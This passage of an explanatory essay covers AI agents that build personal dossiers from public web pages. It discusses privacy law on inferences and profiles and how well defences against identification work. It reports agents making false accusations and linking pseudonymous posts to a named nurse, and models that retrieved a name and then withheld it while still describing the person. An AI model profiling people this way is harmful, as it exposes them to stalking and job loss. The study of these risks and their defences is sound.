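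Nearly every volunteer found a mistake. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of statements were false. At that rate, a dossier with 300 statements would contain nine false ones, and a reader would have no easy way to pick them out. The agent mistook a cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, an error that could lead to someone losing a job.

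*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a cheaper version, which produces a profile for less than $3 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models without web access found very little about the same people, so the facts came from searching rather than training.

### Practical obscurity

Paleka and colleagues argue that agents make investigations cheap and so erode the obscurity that Solove wants to protect. American lawyers call it "practical obscurity". The US Supreme Court relied on the idea in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), when it allowed the FBI to withhold a compiled criminal record even though the separate entries came from public sources. The EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning in 2014, in the case that established the right to be forgotten. A man wanted Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about his debts, and the court sided with him because a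 search on a name assembles a profile that no single page provides.

Combining pages can create a harm that none of them causes alone. A reader can learn where Ruth works from the newspaper story and where she lives from the neighbour's post. A stalker who also finds the remark about night shifts can work out when her house is likely to be empty. The pseudonymous complaints about her hospital are harmless to her until someone connects them with the nurse in the newspaper, and then she may lose her job.

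Only some of this was possible already. Search engines find pages, people-search sites sell addresses, and data brokers have compiled profiles for decades. An ordinary search for Ruth's name turns up the listing with her address. These tools are much less help in finding the pseudonymous posts or the affair, which no broker had for sale. The investigators also had these tools, but they paid about 18 times as much for the same answers.

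The price difference matters most when someone wants to investigate many people. At the rates in that test, looking into 10,000 employees or protesters would cost $2.84 million with investigators and $160,000 with the agent. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview was testing a tool that uses a face match to find a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

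### Do the carve-outs cover inferences and profiles?

Exemptions for publicly available data were written with pages and records in mind. Their wording suggests that they often don't cover conclusions drawn from public pages, although courts have rarely had to decide the question.

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to work out that Ruth wrote the forum posts. The posts and the newspaper story are both public, but no page connects them. California's exclusion for publicly available information should not apply to that connection, because neither Ruth nor a newspaper nor a government office has made it available. The attorney general's opinion on inferences supports this reading. The employer might still argue that the identity of a nurse who criticises hospital staffing is a matter of public concern, but the exclusion for such matters could not protect a false match.

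A profile that only collects existing facts is harder to challenge in California. The state's definition applies to each item of information, and nothing in it appears to bring excluded items back under the law when a company combines them. Ruth could then have no rights over an accurate file of her eviction, her illness and her workplace, even though that file may well harm her more than a company's guess about her would.

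India's exclusion covers data Ruth herself made public, so it would not cover someone else's conclusion about her. Singapore's consent exception depends on whether data is generally available. A newly inferred link is not generally available, but it arguably becomes so if a company posts it on an open website, and another company could then collect it without her consent.

European law avoids these distinctions because it treats the source pages, the inference and the profile all as personal data. Each use needs a legal ground, and a company that infers an illness is also subject to the prohibition on processing health data. But the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it may not apply to a neighbour who has a chatbot investigate Ruth for his private use, though it still applies to the company that runs the chatbot. California's act regulates businesses, so it would not apply to the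 neighbour either.

### Defences and how well they work

Wen and Li measured several defences on 143 of their artificial interviews. They chose interviews that at least one model had already solved, which is why the starting figure is so high. The percentages are averages over 12 model set-ups.

| Defence | Interviewees identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar identifiers | 62.0% |
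| Masking and paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting phrases that earlier attacks had relied on | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Ordinary masking did little, and the best model still identified 85.3% of the interviewees, because a job, a project and a few dates can identify someone without a name. Adding false details worked better, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make the text less truthful and may point to an innocent person.

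#### Refusals

The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest average effect, but its effect was also the least consistent. Two set-ups named nobody when given the instruction, while Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with it than without it. When models withheld a name, they had already retrieved it in 37% of cases, and in 58% of cases they still described the person in some detail, occasionally well enough for a reader to identify them.

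A user who runs a model on their own computer can leave the instruction out. Lermen and colleagues are also pessimistic about refusals in commercial services, because much of the work is summarising and comparing texts, which looks harmless. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT explained an approach to mass political profiling but then declined to supply a working script.

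The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) reports in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* that 42% of the volunteers who had read their own dossiers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. Paleka and colleagues want developers to test models for intrusive investigation before release, as they already do for cyberattacks.

#### Limits on bulk access

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can download users' posts, detect scrapers and restrict bulk exports. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of these steps. They should hinder mass matching considerably, because it needs a large pool of profiles to compare, but should have little effect on an agent investigating one person, since a few dozen page visits look much like ordinary browsing.

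#### Removing pages at the source

Taking down a page, or getting search engines to drop it, makes it harder for agents to find, and finding the right page was the step at which they most often failed. In Wen and Li's tests, models that had found a page naming the right person identified them 91% of the time, but even the best set-up found such a page for only 53% of interviewees. Blocking retrieval would still leave two of the strongest models with about half of their successful identifications, because they already had information about those people from training. Private individuals should benefit more, as the models in *Profiling for Pennies* had so little information about their subjects without the web.

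Planting false information seems to offer little protection. Ifanr describes a test in which one volunteer changed a birth year and home town online and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper. In its dossier, the agent noted signs of deliberate obfuscation, and the invented girlfriend raised the cost of the investigation by only 5%.

Ruth can delete her blog post and forum account, and in California she can have brokers delete much of the people-search listing. She has less control over what other people post. One volunteer's dossier named her father, a colonel, although neither had ever publicly mentioned that they were related.
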